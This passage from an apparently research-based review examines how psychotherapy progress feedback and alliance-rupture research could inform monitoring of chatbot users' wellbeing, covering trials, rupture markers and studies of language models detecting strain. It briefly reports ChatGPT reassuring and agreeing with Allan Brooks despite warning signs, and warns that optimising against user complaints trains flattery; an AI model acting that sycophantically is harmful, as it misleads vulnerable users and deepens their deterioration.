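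A British trial with 2,233 patients (Delgadillo and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to isolating the effect of the expected course. *Using progress feedback to enhance treatment outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and Wolpert, 2025) reports that the therapists in the two groups differed only in whether they had access to the warnings, and that patients who were not on track did better when their therapists had access. But those therapists had also learned how to work through obstacles with their supervisors, so the warnings alone may not have been enough.

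### Why the estimates differ

Lambert's group reports larger benefits than other researchers do. A 2010 summary by Shimokawa, Lambert and Smart reported that, in the group's early trials, feedback with support tools cut deterioration among clients who were not on track from 20.1% to 5.5% and raised the share with a good outcome from 22.3% to 55.5%. *Collecting and Delivering Progress Feedback* (Lambert, Whipple and Kleinstäuber, 2018) reviewed 24 studies of the two most common systems and again concluded that feedback reduced deterioration. Two-thirds of the studies favoured feedback.

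*Routine use of patient reported outcome measures (PROMs) for improving treatment* (Kendrick, El-Gohary and colleagues, 2016) is the most sceptical review. It comes from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. It covered research up to May 2015 and found no clear benefit for clients as a whole. The table uses figures that de Jong and colleagues collected for their 2025 review.

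| Meta-analysis | Studies | All clients (d) | Clients not on track (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shimokawa and colleagues, 2010 | 6 | not reported | 0.53 |
| Kendrick and colleagues, 2016 | 12 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Lambert and colleagues, 2018, OQ studies only | 10 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| de Jong and colleagues, 2021 | 58 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Part of the gap comes from which clients the researchers counted. The 0.53 is from an analysis of clients who received feedback as planned. Barkham and colleagues report that the figure fell to 0.28 when Shimokawa and colleagues included everyone assigned to feedback. The lower number is a better guide to the effect a clinic would get, because some feedback always goes undelivered.

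The choice of studies also matters. When De Jong and colleagues reran their 2021 analysis on the studies that Lambert's group had used, they got 0.36 for not-on-track clients, close to the group's 0.33, so the statistics did not cause the difference between the two analyses. Their larger pool includes many studies of a rival system, the Partners for Change Outcome Management System, in which client and therapist discuss a few short ratings in the session. It did well for clients in general (0.24) but had little effect on those who were not on track (0.08). The OQ system, which is meant to help clients who are doing badly, had a smaller effect on clients in general (0.13) than on those who were not on track (0.25). Nearly all the early OQ trials also took place in one university's counselling centre, where the clients were students.

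The results may also be biased, because in most of the trials the questionnaire that produced the feedback also measured the outcome. A client who has discussed the scores with a therapist every week may want to show progress on that form, especially with the therapist in the room. In de Jong and colleagues' meta-analysis, the effect on all clients was 0.19 when the study used the same questionnaire for both purposes and 0.08 when it used a separate one. Effects also shrank over the years and were about twice as large in the United States as elsewhere.

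Kendrick and colleagues called for studies in which outcome assessors don't know who received feedback and which deal better with participants who drop out. They also wanted researchers to look for harms and to follow patients for longer than six months. Only four of the studies in the 2021 meta-analysis followed clients after treatment, and their results did not reliably show whether the benefit lasts.

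Feedback very probably helps clients a little, and probably helps those who are not on track somewhat more. Nobody has firmly established that it prevents deterioration, at least outside trials run by its developers.

### Therapists who ignore the warning

Therapists often don't use the scores. In a Dutch trial that de Jong and colleagues describe, only half of the therapists actively used the feedback, and only their clients benefited from it. In an American trial by Bickman and colleagues, a third of the clinicians never opened a report. The same group later ran a trial at two sites and found no effect at the site where the clinic had failed to implement the system. Small average effects may therefore be partly due to feedback going unread. But therapists who choose to read it may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so the results for active users probably overstate the benefit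 of requiring everyone to use it.

A 2024 trial, described in a 2025 review by de Jong and colleagues, examined how warnings affect therapists' expectations. Therapists estimated each client's chance of improving at sessions 1, 5 and 10. Those in the control group, who received no feedback, were too optimistic throughout. Those who received warnings and support tools had become less optimistic by session 10, and their clients did better than the control group's. A third group received feedback without warnings. Their clients also improved, though the therapists remained as optimistic as the control group. Correcting optimism may be part of how warnings work, but feedback can evidently help without it.

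Later research has not solved the basic problem. *The Use of Routine Outcome Monitoring in Clinical Supervision*, a review from September 2026, still describes monitoring as underused and says its benefit depends on whether therapists can interpret the scores and use them in their decisions. *Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders*, a trial protocol from January 2026, says earlier studies were often too small and did not always ensure that therapists used the feedback. The planned trial will test high-frequency web-based monitoring, which is closer to what a chatbot could offer than one questionnaire per session.

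Feedback can also do harm. Barkham and colleagues cite two trials in which severely ill patients seemed to react badly to discouraging scores when no support tools were available. In another trial, patients with certain personality disorders were more distressed over the first six months when they and their therapists received feedback, though the difference had disappeared by nine months.

### What carries over to a chatbot

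The therapists in Hannan's study could sometimes see that a client was worse and still expect the therapy to end well. Similarly, ChatGPT listed Allan Brooks's warning signs and then reassured him. A therapist's optimism and a chatbot's sycophancy both lead to reassurance. A fixed rule that runs outside the conversation isn't affected by either, and it would take only a few lines of code.

The rule does need a score, and a chatbot has no questionnaire, so it would have to rely on a *user-state estimate*, a score or label for how the user is doing that a model infers from the conversation. The formula for reliable change works for any score, so it can be used to work out how reliable such an estimate has to be. With the OQ-45's reliability of 0.93, a person has to change by about 0.7 standard deviations before the change can be distinguished from noise. With a reliability of 0.7, this rises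 to 1.5 standard deviations, and with 0.5 to almost 2. A monitor with a noisy estimate would therefore miss everyone except the people who got dramatically worse, unless it averaged many readings. A company could measure the noise by comparing estimates for the same users a few days apart, when little in their lives had changed.

Another problem is that chatbot users have no scheduled sessions. Therapy clients fill in the OQ-45 before each appointment, whether they have had a good week or a bad one, while chatbot users write when they feel like it. Someone who turns to the assistant only when upset will always look distressed, and someone who stops writing may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or gone into hospital. Averaging the estimates over calendar weeks would help with uneven use, but there would still be no estimate for weeks when the user didn't write.

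Most chatbot users have no treatment goal either. People usually start therapy because they are distressed, and both they and their therapists hope for improvement, which is why a client who stays the same gets a warning. There is no reason to expect someone who uses an assistant for spreadsheets to be happier by the seventh conversation. The natural expected course for such a user is a flat line at their own usual level, but using a flat line loses much of the early warning. If the woman in the example had been measured against a flat line at 80, with the same boundaries, her score of 89 at session 5 would not have triggered even a yellow warning. An improving course makes sense only for people who have said they are using the assistant to get better.

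An expected course also has to come from data. Finch and colleagues had repeated scores from more than 11,000 people in treatment. A large chatbot company has far more users but does not know how they are doing. It could ask volunteers to use the assistant as usual and fill in a short weekly questionnaire for several months. Their scores would show how much people normally fluctuate and which changes tend to last. Curves from therapy clients would be a poor substitute because those clients started out distressed and were receiving professional help.

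The results for support tools suggest that a company should decide what a warning will lead to before building it. *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* (2024) describes the signal as an "if" that should prompt a specific "then", such as looking into a client's recent loss of social support. Giving therapists only raw scores did almost nothing for their failing cases, and a dashboard that nobody acts on would presumably do as little for users. Two of the four obstacles in the OQ system's second questionnaire, lack of support and stressful events, apply to anyone, so an assistant could ask about them.

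Software can respond to every warning, whereas half of the Dutch therapists did not use theirs, but it would also respond to the false ones. If a chatbot's warnings were as accurate as the OQ system's, four out of five would concern people who were not going to deteriorate, and there would be no therapist to judge which to follow up. The response therefore has to do little harm when the warning is wrong. Showing users their scores may not meet that standard, because telling a severely depressed person that most people are better by now could have the same effect as the discouraging feedback in the trials, and nobody would be there to notice.

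## Recognising strain between user and assistant

When the OQ system flags a client as not on track, a second questionnaire covers four possible obstacles, including the alliance. Comparing scores with an expected course takes weeks. Strain in the alliance can show in the conversation within a few messages, which makes it attractive to monitor, although the kind that is easiest to see is often not the most important.

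### The three parts of an alliance

Most research on the alliance between therapist and patient follows the psychologist Edward Bordin, who in 1979 divided it into agreement on goals, agreement on tasks, and a bond. *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (Safran, Muran and Eubanks-Carter, 2011) gives an example of trouble with each. They disagree about goals when the patient wants immediate relief from panic but the therapist thinks the goal should be insight. They disagree about tasks when the patient wants to make sense of the past but the therapist prefers to work on the present. The bond is strained when the patient feels patronised. One of these problems tends to lead to another, since a patient whose therapist won't negotiate about goals may soon feel disrespected as well.

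Therapy clients who have a stronger alliance with their therapist tend to do better. *The role of interpersonal coordination dynamics in alliance rupture and repair processes* cites a meta-analysis of 295 studies, with more than 30,000 patients, that found a correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcome. This means the two measures share about 8% of their variation (0.28 squared), which is modest but unusually consistent for psychotherapy research.

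All three parts have rough equivalents in a chat. The woman who quarrelled with her sister may have wanted to talk it through, while the assistant tried to solve it, which is a disagreement about the goal. A student who wants to learn to program but keeps receiving finished code disagrees with the assistant about the task. When a user feels lectured, the problem is with the bond.

Assistants also cause strain by refusing requests, which therapists seldom do. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) compares an abrupt safety refusal to a rupture, because users who have come to see the assistant as caring may feel rejected. According to *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), users either escalate or stop interacting when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word.

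Those two reactions match the two types of rupture that psychotherapists distinguish. In a *confrontation* rupture, the client moves against the therapist or the work, for example by complaining. In a *withdrawal* rupture, the client moves away, for example by changing the subject. Trained raters use a manual called the Rupture Resolution Rating System (3RS) to find both types in recorded sessions. *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (Lee, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) adapts 14 markers from the 3RS to conversations with chatbots. The invented examples below concern a man whose partner has moved out and who talks to an assistant most evenings.

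| Type | Marker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Denial | The assistant asks how he is after a night of crying, and he writes "totally fine". |
| Withdrawal | Minimal response | The assistant asks what the weekend was like, and he writes "ok". |
| Withdrawal | Abstract communication | The assistant asks what he misses about her, and he writes that attachment is a complicated concept. |
| Withdrawal | Avoidant storytelling | The assistant asks again, and he tells a long story about his cousin's divorce. |
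| Withdrawal | Deference | The assistant suggests keeping a diary. He writes "great idea, thank you!" and never mentions it again. |
| Withdrawal | Split between content and feeling | He writes that she has blocked his number and adds three laughing emojis. |
| Withdrawal | Self-criticism | The assistant asks about the diary, and he writes "I'm useless, don't waste your time". |
| Confrontation | Complaint about the chatbot | The assistant offers sympathy, and he writes "you sound like a leaflet". |
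| Confrontation | Complaint about activities | The assistant proposes a list of his strengths, and he asks how a list is supposed to help. |
| Confrontation | Complaint about the set-up | He asks why he has to explain everything again in each new chat. |
| Confrontation | Complaint about progress | He writes "two weeks of this and I feel exactly the same". |
| Confrontation | Rejecting an intervention | The assistant suggests ringing a friend, and he writes "no. next". |
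| Confrontation | Defensiveness | The assistant asks whether he is drinking more, and he writes "I've got it under control, why are you asking?" |
| Confrontation | Effort to control | He writes "stop asking questions and just agree with me". |

Several of these messages might not indicate strain if they came from a different user. One of the clinicians in Lee and colleagues' study pointed out that short answers don't indicate a rupture when a client always gives short answers. People also routinely give software orders, so controlling behaviour is weaker evidence of strain in a chat than in a therapist's office. A monitor would do better to look for changes from the user's usual manner, just as it would compare a mood score with the user's usual level.

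### The client who agrees

Deference deserves the most attention because it is easy to mistake for success. Safran and colleagues describe Liz, a 26-year-old with a history of depression and of relationships with domineering men. Her therapy seemed to be going reasonably well, but her therapist noticed that he kept asking her concrete questions to keep things running smoothly. He began to doubt that she felt much about what she was saying, and told her so. When he said that each of them seemed to be asking the other to take the lead, she said he was in charge because he was the doctor. It emerged that she wanted to know exactly what he wanted so that she would not disappoint him, and that she did the same with her partners and then resented it.

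Until then, Liz had said nothing that would have looked like a complaint. *Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models* describes similar signs in clients, who may become more polite, more compliant or emotionally flatter when they feel misunderstood. A system that learns from thumbs-up ratings or looks for negative words would treat the politeness as approval.

Asking the client doesn't reliably reveal strain either. *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration* describes a client, L., whose ratings of the alliance became flat and almost perfect after the third session. He reported no ruptures during the whole treatment. His therapist's ratings were lower and fluctuated, and she reported ruptures in each of the first three sessions, including his habit of wandering off topic. In *You can't really have a relationship with them*, a case study of an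 adolescent who dropped out of therapy, both client and therapist rated the alliance just above average at every assessment. But the ratings declined gradually, so their direction was more informative than their level.

Liz's therapist found the problem by noticing his own behaviour. A monitor could try the same approach by tracking how much the assistant contributes to the conversation. If the assistant's messages get longer while the user's get shorter, and the assistant introduces every new topic, the user may have withdrawn, even if they say thank you in every reply. Nobody seems to have tested this, and some users like long answers, but the monitor would not have to judge anyone's feelings.

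### Patients, therapists and observers disagree

Researchers can find ruptures directly by asking the patient, asking the therapist, or having someone else study the session. They usually ask patients and therapists whether they experienced any tension, misunderstanding, conflict or disagreement, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("constantly"). Any answer above 1 counts as a rupture.

Safran and colleagues review a study by Sommerfeld and colleagues of 151 sessions of psychodynamic therapy. Patients reported ruptures in 42% of the sessions, and judges reading the transcripts found them in 77%, but the patients' reports were not significantly associated with the judges' findings. If patients had just been less sensitive than the judges, the ruptures they reported should have been concentrated in the sessions where the judges found one. This suggests that patients and observers notice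 different things, though the study had only five patients.

Therapists report more ruptures than patients do. Eames and Roth found this in a study of 30 patients, and it also held in two larger data sets. *Session-to-session effects of alliance ruptures in outpatient CBT* (Rubel, Zilcha-Mano and Lutz, 2018) followed 1,210 patients at a German clinic that offers cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). *Automatic Identification of Ruptures in Transcribed Psychotherapy Sessions* (Tsakalidis, Atzil-Slonim and colleagues, 2021) used Hebrew sessions from a university clinic.

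| Study | Patients reported a rupture | Therapists reported one | Observers found one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sommerfeld and colleagues, 151 sessions | 42% | – | 77% |
| Eames and Roth, 30 patients | 19% | 43% | – |
| Tsakalidis and colleagues, 801 sessions | 22% | 48% | – |
| Rubel and colleagues, 38,994 sessions | 8.5% | 34.4% | – |

Tsakalidis and colleagues' counts also show how little clients' and therapists' reports of ruptures overlap. Therapists reported a rupture in 108 (60%) of the 180 sessions in which the client reported one, but also in 45% of the sessions in which the client reported none.

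A monitor therefore has no single correct standard to match. A system trained on users' own reports would learn to miss strain that users don't notice or don't like to admit, while one trained on observers' labels would find more strain, including some that users would deny. Trained observers agree with one another, which makes their labels reproducible but not necessarily correct. In *Pattern formation, ruptures, and repairs in treatments of personality disorders*, after about 50 hours of training, two raters' agreement was 0.84 for withdrawal and 0.69 for confrontation, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

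### Whether noticing and repairing helps

Ruptures in therapy are associated with worse outcomes. Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026), in *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes*, pooled studies that measured ruptures directly and found a correlation of −0.21 with outcome, though only four studies, with 301 clients, met their criteria. Rubel and colleagues provide better evidence on timing because they compared each patient's sessions with the same patient's other sessions. Patients started a session with worse symptoms when they had reported a rupture in the previous one, even after adjusting for earlier symptoms. Stable differences between patients, such as a difficult personality, can't explain this result, but a bad week could still cause both the rupture and the symptoms.

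Roei Chen, Dana Atzil-Slonim and colleagues studied 84 clients to see whether it matters if the therapist notices a rupture. According to Rubel and colleagues' summary, the alliance recovered more and clients' functioning declined less when both therapist and client had recognised the rupture than when only the client had. Rubel and colleagues advise caution, partly because the study inferred ruptures from drops in alliance ratings. An unusually low rating tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, regardless of what anyone does. If therapists mostly recognised the biggest drops, those ratings would have had the most room to recover.

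In Rubel and colleagues' own data, recognising a rupture seemed to help the relationship but not the patient's symptoms. The next alliance rating fell less when both patient and therapist had reported the rupture than when only one had, but symptoms were worst after sessions in which both had reported one. The timing of the ratings may explain this difference. Patients rated their symptoms at the start of the next session and the alliance at the end, after a therapist who knew about the problem had had an hour to work on it. Ruptures that both people notice may also be more serious.

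*Repair* is anything that restores the alliance, such as clearing up a misunderstanding, changing the task, or asking what went wrong and admitting a share of the blame. *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders* describes the main evidence, a 2018 meta-analysis by Eubanks, Muran and Safran of 11 studies with 1,314 patients. Patients whose treatment included repaired ruptures had better outcomes (correlation 0.29, 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.47). An earlier analysis by Safran and colleagues of three studies with 148 patients found a correlation of 0.24.

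These correlations don't show that repair causes patients to improve. A patient with milder problems or more trust in other people may find it easier both to make up after an argument and to recover. A skilled therapist may be good at repair and at the other parts of therapy. Improvement can also come first, since a patient who feels better is likely to rate the therapist more generously.

The way researchers measure repair makes this last problem worse. One study that Safran and colleagues included defined a rupture as a drop of at least one point on an alliance questionnaire, and counted it as repaired if the score returned to within a quarter of a point of its old level in three to five sessions. The definition didn't include anything the therapist did, so the study could record a repair when a patient's mood had dipped and then lifted on its own.

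Comparing patients with themselves gives less encouraging results. Rubel and colleagues asked patients who had reported a rupture how far it had been resolved by the end of the session. The answer did not predict the patient's symptoms or alliance rating at the next session. Patients who generally rated their ruptures as well repaired had worse symptoms, both from session to session and at the end of treatment. Some of them may, like Liz, have said the problem was solved because the therapist seemed to want that, but the data can't test this explanation. Repair could still work over a longer period than a week, and a single question is a crude measure of it.

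To test whether repairing ruptures improves outcomes, researchers would train some therapists, chosen at random, to repair them and compare their patients with those of the other therapists. In 2011, Safran and colleagues pooled eight studies of such training and reported a large correlation of 0.65, but this figure measured how much the patients of trained therapists changed from the beginning to the end of therapy, and most patients improve during therapy anyway. The 2018 meta-analysis found no statistically significant effect of training on patients' outcomes, according to *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training*. *A 21st Century Principle-Based Training Approach to Psychotherapy* credits the training with better repair and outcomes in six studies, one of them a randomised trial. Two of the researchers who wrote it are developing an online version of the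 training.

Noticing ruptures is probably worthwhile, if only because they precede bad weeks, and unresolved ones precede dropout. The case that repairing them improves mental health is much weaker, even when human therapists do it.

### Language models and scripted ruptures

Lee and colleagues tested whether language models can recognise ruptures. They wrote 21 scenarios of about five turns each, 14 with one rupture marker and seven with two. They gave the scenarios to ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Thinking. They also had 22 mental health experts, some still in training, judge seven scenarios each.

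| | Correct category (of six) | Correct marker (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100% | 100% |
| Claude | 100% | 95.2% |
| ChatGPT | 100% | 90.5% |
| Experts | 73.4% | 55.8% |

Lee and colleagues adapted the scenarios from the 3RS manual, so the "correct" answer was the marker each scenario had been written to illustrate. They also put the manual's definitions in the models' prompt. Matching a definition to an example is much easier than finding strain in an ordinary conversation, where people's behaviour doesn't fit the definitions so neatly, so the results don't show that the models understand ruptures better than clinicians do. The manual may also have been in the models' training data. *Exploring the application of large language models in coding* (2026), a study of a different rating scale for therapy sessions, recommends using material from outside the manual and checking for this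 kind of exposure.

The experts' results also suggest that the test partly measured knowledge of the manual. Experts who were moderately or very familiar with the 3RS chose the right category 80% of the time, compared with 64% for the rest, while years of clinical experience made no significant difference. In one scenario, all seven experts identified minimal responses where the reference label was defensiveness, so the label itself may be wrong.

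Finally, every scenario contained a rupture, so the test could not measure how often the models would wrongly detect one in a harmless conversation. This matters because most of the conversations a monitor checks are harmless.

The models also wrote a reply to repair each rupture. The experts rated these replies 2.99 out of 5 on average, with no reliable difference between the three models. They often liked how the replies began by acknowledging the problem without making it worse. But they complained that the models moved too quickly to solutions, assumed feelings the user had not expressed and sounded scripted. One expert said a chatbot that admits a fault only after the user has pointed it out seems to be "trying to frantically repair".

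This rating is hard to interpret because the experts did not rate any replies written by humans. They might also have given a 3 to a therapist's single written reply, especially those who described repair as gradual. Lee and colleagues also found that the models relied on a narrow set of strategies, but the researchers had told each model to choose one per scenario, while the experts could describe several. The complaints about haste are more convincing than the rating, since the experts made them repeatedly and about specific replies.

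A live conversation is harder than a script, because strain develops as the two sides react to each other. *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (Chai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulates 228 whole sessions between a client and a counsellor, both played by language models. Each client has a hidden alliance state, which is intact, slightly ruptured, seriously ruptured or under repair. Before the session, the program uses the client's profile to work out a few things that will hurt them. Marcus, for instance, is afraid to go to the cinema alone and expects people to judge him for having no company. If the counsellor presses him for details after he has hesitated, fixed rules move his hidden state towards a rupture, and he starts to give answers like "I don't know. It's probably nothing."

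A separate observer infers the state from the dialogue alone. It detected 57 of 59 major ruptures (96.6%) and 95 of 117 minor ones (81.2%) within two of the counsellor's turns. It raised 29 false alarms in 5,635 opportunities (0.5%).

These results are a useful check that the parts of the system work together, and they include a false-alarm rate, which Lee and colleagues' test could not provide. But the simulator decided when a rupture had occurred and then told the client how to show it, using markers condensed from the 3RS. GPT-6 Luna both played the client and looked for signs of rupture. Chai and colleagues say that their clients tend to show strain more clearly than real ones and that the detection rates should not be extrapolated to real counselling. Twenty licensed therapists judged a sample of the ruptures fairly plausible, at 3.72 out of 5, but a plausible rupture can still be much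 easier to spot than a typical one.

### Tests on real sessions

Results on real sessions are far more modest. Tsakalidis and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Goldberg and colleagues that tried to predict clients' alliance ratings from 1,235 transcripts. The best model was only 0.02 more accurate than giving every session the average rating. *Using Topic Models to Identify Clients' Functioning Levels and Alliance Ruptures* (2021) did better. It used the topics clients discussed to identify ruptures and how well clients were functioning, with 65% to 75% accuracy.

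Tsakalidis and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on sessions in which clients and therapists had reported ruptures, and tested it on clients it had not seen. It scored 61.9 out of 100 on ruptures reported by the client, against 59.0 for a program that always answered "no rupture", and 46.7 against 37.5 on those reported by the therapist. They emphasise that the model flagged 29 of the 72 sessions (40%) in which the client had noticed a rupture and the therapist had not, and that most of these were withdrawals. Catching ruptures that the therapist misses is a promising use for a monitor, but therapists reported ruptures in almost half of all sessions, and a program that flagged sessions at random at that rate would have caught 48% of the 72. The result is impressive only if the model flagged a far smaller share of sessions than that.

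Those methods predate modern language models. *CARE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant recent study because it used counselling by text message, which resembles a chatbot conversation much more than a transcript of speech does. After each 50-minute session on a Chinese platform, clients rated the alliance on 12 items, four each for goals, tasks and bond. The researchers collected 793 sessions from 82 clients. Two experienced counsellors edited written explanations of why the client might have given each rating, and the researchers trained a small language model on both the ratings and the explanations. The table gives the correlation with the clients' own ratings.

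| Who or what rated the session | Goals | Tasks | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's counsellor | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o, without special training | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| The trained model | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

A general model did better than the counsellors, who had just spent 50 minutes with the client, but the comparison is unfair to them because they were filling in their own version of the questionnaire, not trying to guess the client's answers. The trained model's figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose its best version using the same sessions on which they report its performance. A correlation of 0.5 leaves three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Part of that correlation may come from telling satisfied clients apart from dissatisfied ones, whereas a monitor has to notice when one person's view changes.

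One client wrote politely but arrived late and left early, and the model wrongly inferred a high level of respect. Another began by saying that earlier sessions had helped, then gave minimal answers and stopped taking part. The model gave too much weight to the praise and missed the decline. Both errors involved deferential clients, for whom a monitor would be most useful.

Models agree better with observers than with clients. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a model to measure rapport, the bond part of the alliance, in transcripts of real therapy. On a sample of the transcripts, the model's scores agreed well with those of trained student raters, at 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Because the model and the raters read the same words, this shows that a model can replace a human reader,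 but not that either judged the client's feelings correctly. The study also found no association between rapport in one session and how much clients disclosed in the next. *COMPASS* (2024) scores the alliance at every turn of more than 950 sessions, a level of detail that would suit a monitor. However, its evidence is that the scores help to distinguish patients' diagnoses, which they could do without measuring the alliance correctly.

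Models do not match clinicians on every subtle judgement. In *Using LLMs as a clinician support for detecting defense mechanisms* (2026), clinicians reading therapy transcripts agreed well with one another about how patients protected themselves from painful feelings, but agreed poorly with ChatGPT and Gemini. None of these studies tested a current language model on real sessions that trained raters had coded with the 3RS, counting both what it missed and what it wrongly flagged. Enough coded recordings exist for such a test, and we would learn more about a future monitor from it than from another set of scripted scenarios.

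### A good bond with a bad outcome

Even a perfect rupture detector would miss some of the worst cases. Allan Brooks and ChatGPT, for example, had a strong alliance by Bordin's definition, because they agreed on the goal and the tasks, and Brooks trusted ChatGPT over his own brother. The two came into open conflict only when Brooks was getting better.

Bordin's definition of alliance works in therapy because the therapist has an independent view of what would be good for the client. Agreement on a goal is valuable when two people with different views have reached it. An assistant that adopts whatever goal the user proposes will always agree, so a high alliance score is evidence only that it is agreeable.

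An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and treat useful disagreement as a rupture. Several of the experts in Lee and colleagues' study said that constant agreement holds a client back, and one said that growth may require conflict. Li and colleagues found that alliance scores were higher, especially for tasks, in sessions where the counsellor challenged the client and the client responded well. Scores were lower when the counsellor offered support and the client responded badly. The client's reaction to a challenge was therefore more informative than whether the counsellor had made one.

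If ChatGPT had told Brooks in the first week that his mathematics did not work, he would probably have objected, and a monitor would have recorded a complaint about the chatbot and a rejected intervention. A company that trained its assistant to minimise such markers would be training it to flatter people. Strain is still worth detecting, but a monitor can interpret it only alongside a separate estimate of how the user is doing. If the user is well and annoyed, the assistant should probably change its approach. It should be gentler with a user who is losing touch with reality and annoyed at being contradicted, but it should not start to agree.

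## Estimating the user's state from the conversation

Researchers have inferred things about people from their conversations since the 1990s, but rarely how the person is doing. They first estimated whether callers were satisfied with an automated phone line. Later they tried to predict whether an argument would turn hostile, find when someone's mood changed, and label the emotion in each message. Most of these methods learn from labels that people supply, and those labels largely determine what the methods can detect.

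### Satisfied callers and broken conversations

The developers of early phone systems, which read out train times or emails, wanted to know whether callers were satisfied without surveying all of them. *PARADISE*, a paper from 1997, offered a way to do this. A sample of callers completes a set task and fills in a survey. A regression then finds the weights that best predict the survey score from measurements of the call:

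satisfaction = a × task success − (b₁ × cost₁ + b₂ × cost₂ + …)

The measurements include the length of the call. Once developers know how much weight to give each measurement, they can estimate satisfaction from the measurements alone. For TOOT, a train timetable system, the best predictors were how well the system recognised speech, whether the task succeeded and how long it took. Together they explained 55% of the variation in satisfaction, according to *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*.

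The weights don't transfer reliably. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that when researchers fitted the formula to one system and applied it to another, it worked much better for TOOT than for a voice-dialling system. The formula also could not distinguish between groups of users. Fitted to train enquiries, it would have predicted from Allan Brooks's 300 hours with ChatGPT that he was deeply dissatisfied, although he was thrilled.

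One score per conversation doesn't show where things went wrong, so later models estimated satisfaction after every exchange, using the latest exchange and the previous estimate. In a variant called interaction quality, outside raters score each exchange because callers can't easily do so during a call. The narrower task of dialogue breakdown detection is to identify replies that make it hard for the user to continue. Several annotators label each reply as a breakdown, a possible breakdown or neither, and a model learns to predict their labels.

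These methods still suit the user whose spreadsheet formula keeps returning an error, but they would not have detected a problem in the replies to the man with insomnia.

### Predicting that a conversation will turn hostile

A monitor should ideally warn of problems early, but satisfaction models assess what has already happened. The most developed research on early warning concerns online arguments. *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018) linked the politeness of the opening comments to whether a conversation later went wrong. Its models wrongly predicted attacks in some conversations that remained civil because someone stayed calm or made amends.

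*Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) made the task more realistic. A real conversation can end or derail at any time, so the paper's model updates its forecast after each comment, without information about how many will follow.

Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, studied the best current system, a fairly small language model called Gemma 2 that reads the conversation so far and estimates the probability that it will end in a personal attack. The training labels come from 20,576 conversations on Change My View, a Reddit forum for debating opinions, where moderators mark rude or hostile comments.

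Each conversation has only one label, for how it ended, so developers train the model on everything before the final comment. The model therefore mostly learns what a conversation looks like just before an attack. In use, it has to make a prediction after every comment, and it tends to detect present tension without forecasting whether the tension will pass.

People seem better than the model at telling when a tense conversation will calm down. Nine volunteers read conversations one comment at a time and chose when to raise an alert. In their second round, their overall accuracy was similar to the model's, but they raised false alerts in only 15.6% of the civil conversations, compared with 36.2% for the model. They also missed more attacks, catching 55.6%. The model's tension score averaged 0.61 when the volunteers raised an alert and 0.72 when the model did, so they were not simply waiting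 for more tension. But tension fell immediately after only 24% of their alerts, compared with 61% of the model's, which suggests that they held back when they expected the conversation to calm down.

Kim and colleagues imitated this by having a language model write ten possible next comments whenever the score crossed the threshold. If at least eight of them brought the score back down, the system waited. False alerts fell from 34.3% to 26.7% of civil conversations, but the share of attacks caught also fell, from 76.1% to 68.4%. Raising the threshold until false alerts fell to the same rate would have caught 66.8% of attacks, so most of the improvement did not require simulation.

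Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, had already used simulated continuations to make the forecast itself. They sampled several possible continuations of a conversation and took the majority prediction, which beat earlier models on standard tests. However, Kim and colleagues point out that this system always predicted just before the final comment, which requires knowing when the conversation will end. When they averaged the forecasts from simulated replies in the full task, false alerts became slightly more common. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) took another approach to discussions on GitHub, where programmers share code. A language model first summarises how the participants have been treating one another, which a moderator could read and dispute, and then uses the summary to predict whether the discussion will turn toxic.

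Users who are deteriorating are seldom building up to a personal attack, but a company could use the same approach to predict deterioration. It would collect conversations with known outcomes and learn to predict the outcome from the early part of each one. The logs from the 19 harmed users are not enough for this, because the company would also need conversations from similar users who did not get worse.

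### Finding the moment when someone's mood changed

Research on *moments of change* is closer to detecting deterioration because it follows one person over time. *Identifying Moments of Change from Longitudinal User Text* (2022) defines two kinds. A *switch* is a sudden shift in mood from positive to negative or the reverse. An *escalation* is a gradual progression, such as from neutral to negative to more negative. The task is to label each post in a series of one person's dated posts as a switch, an escalation or no change.

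Annotators read the posts in date order and label those where the mood differs from the recent past. In an example from *Creation and evaluation of timelines for longitudinal user posts* (2023), someone's mood drops sharply in one post and stays low for several more, which counts as a switch.

*LiFT* (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on this task, comparing models given only instructions and a few examples with the same models after special training. The training moved from short counselling exchanges to Twitter disputes about rumours, and then to long series of posts from TalkLife, a peer-support app. It did not include the Reddit posts. The table shows results with three examples in the prompt.

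| Model | TalkLife, instructions only | TalkLife, after training | Reddit, instructions only | Reddit, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

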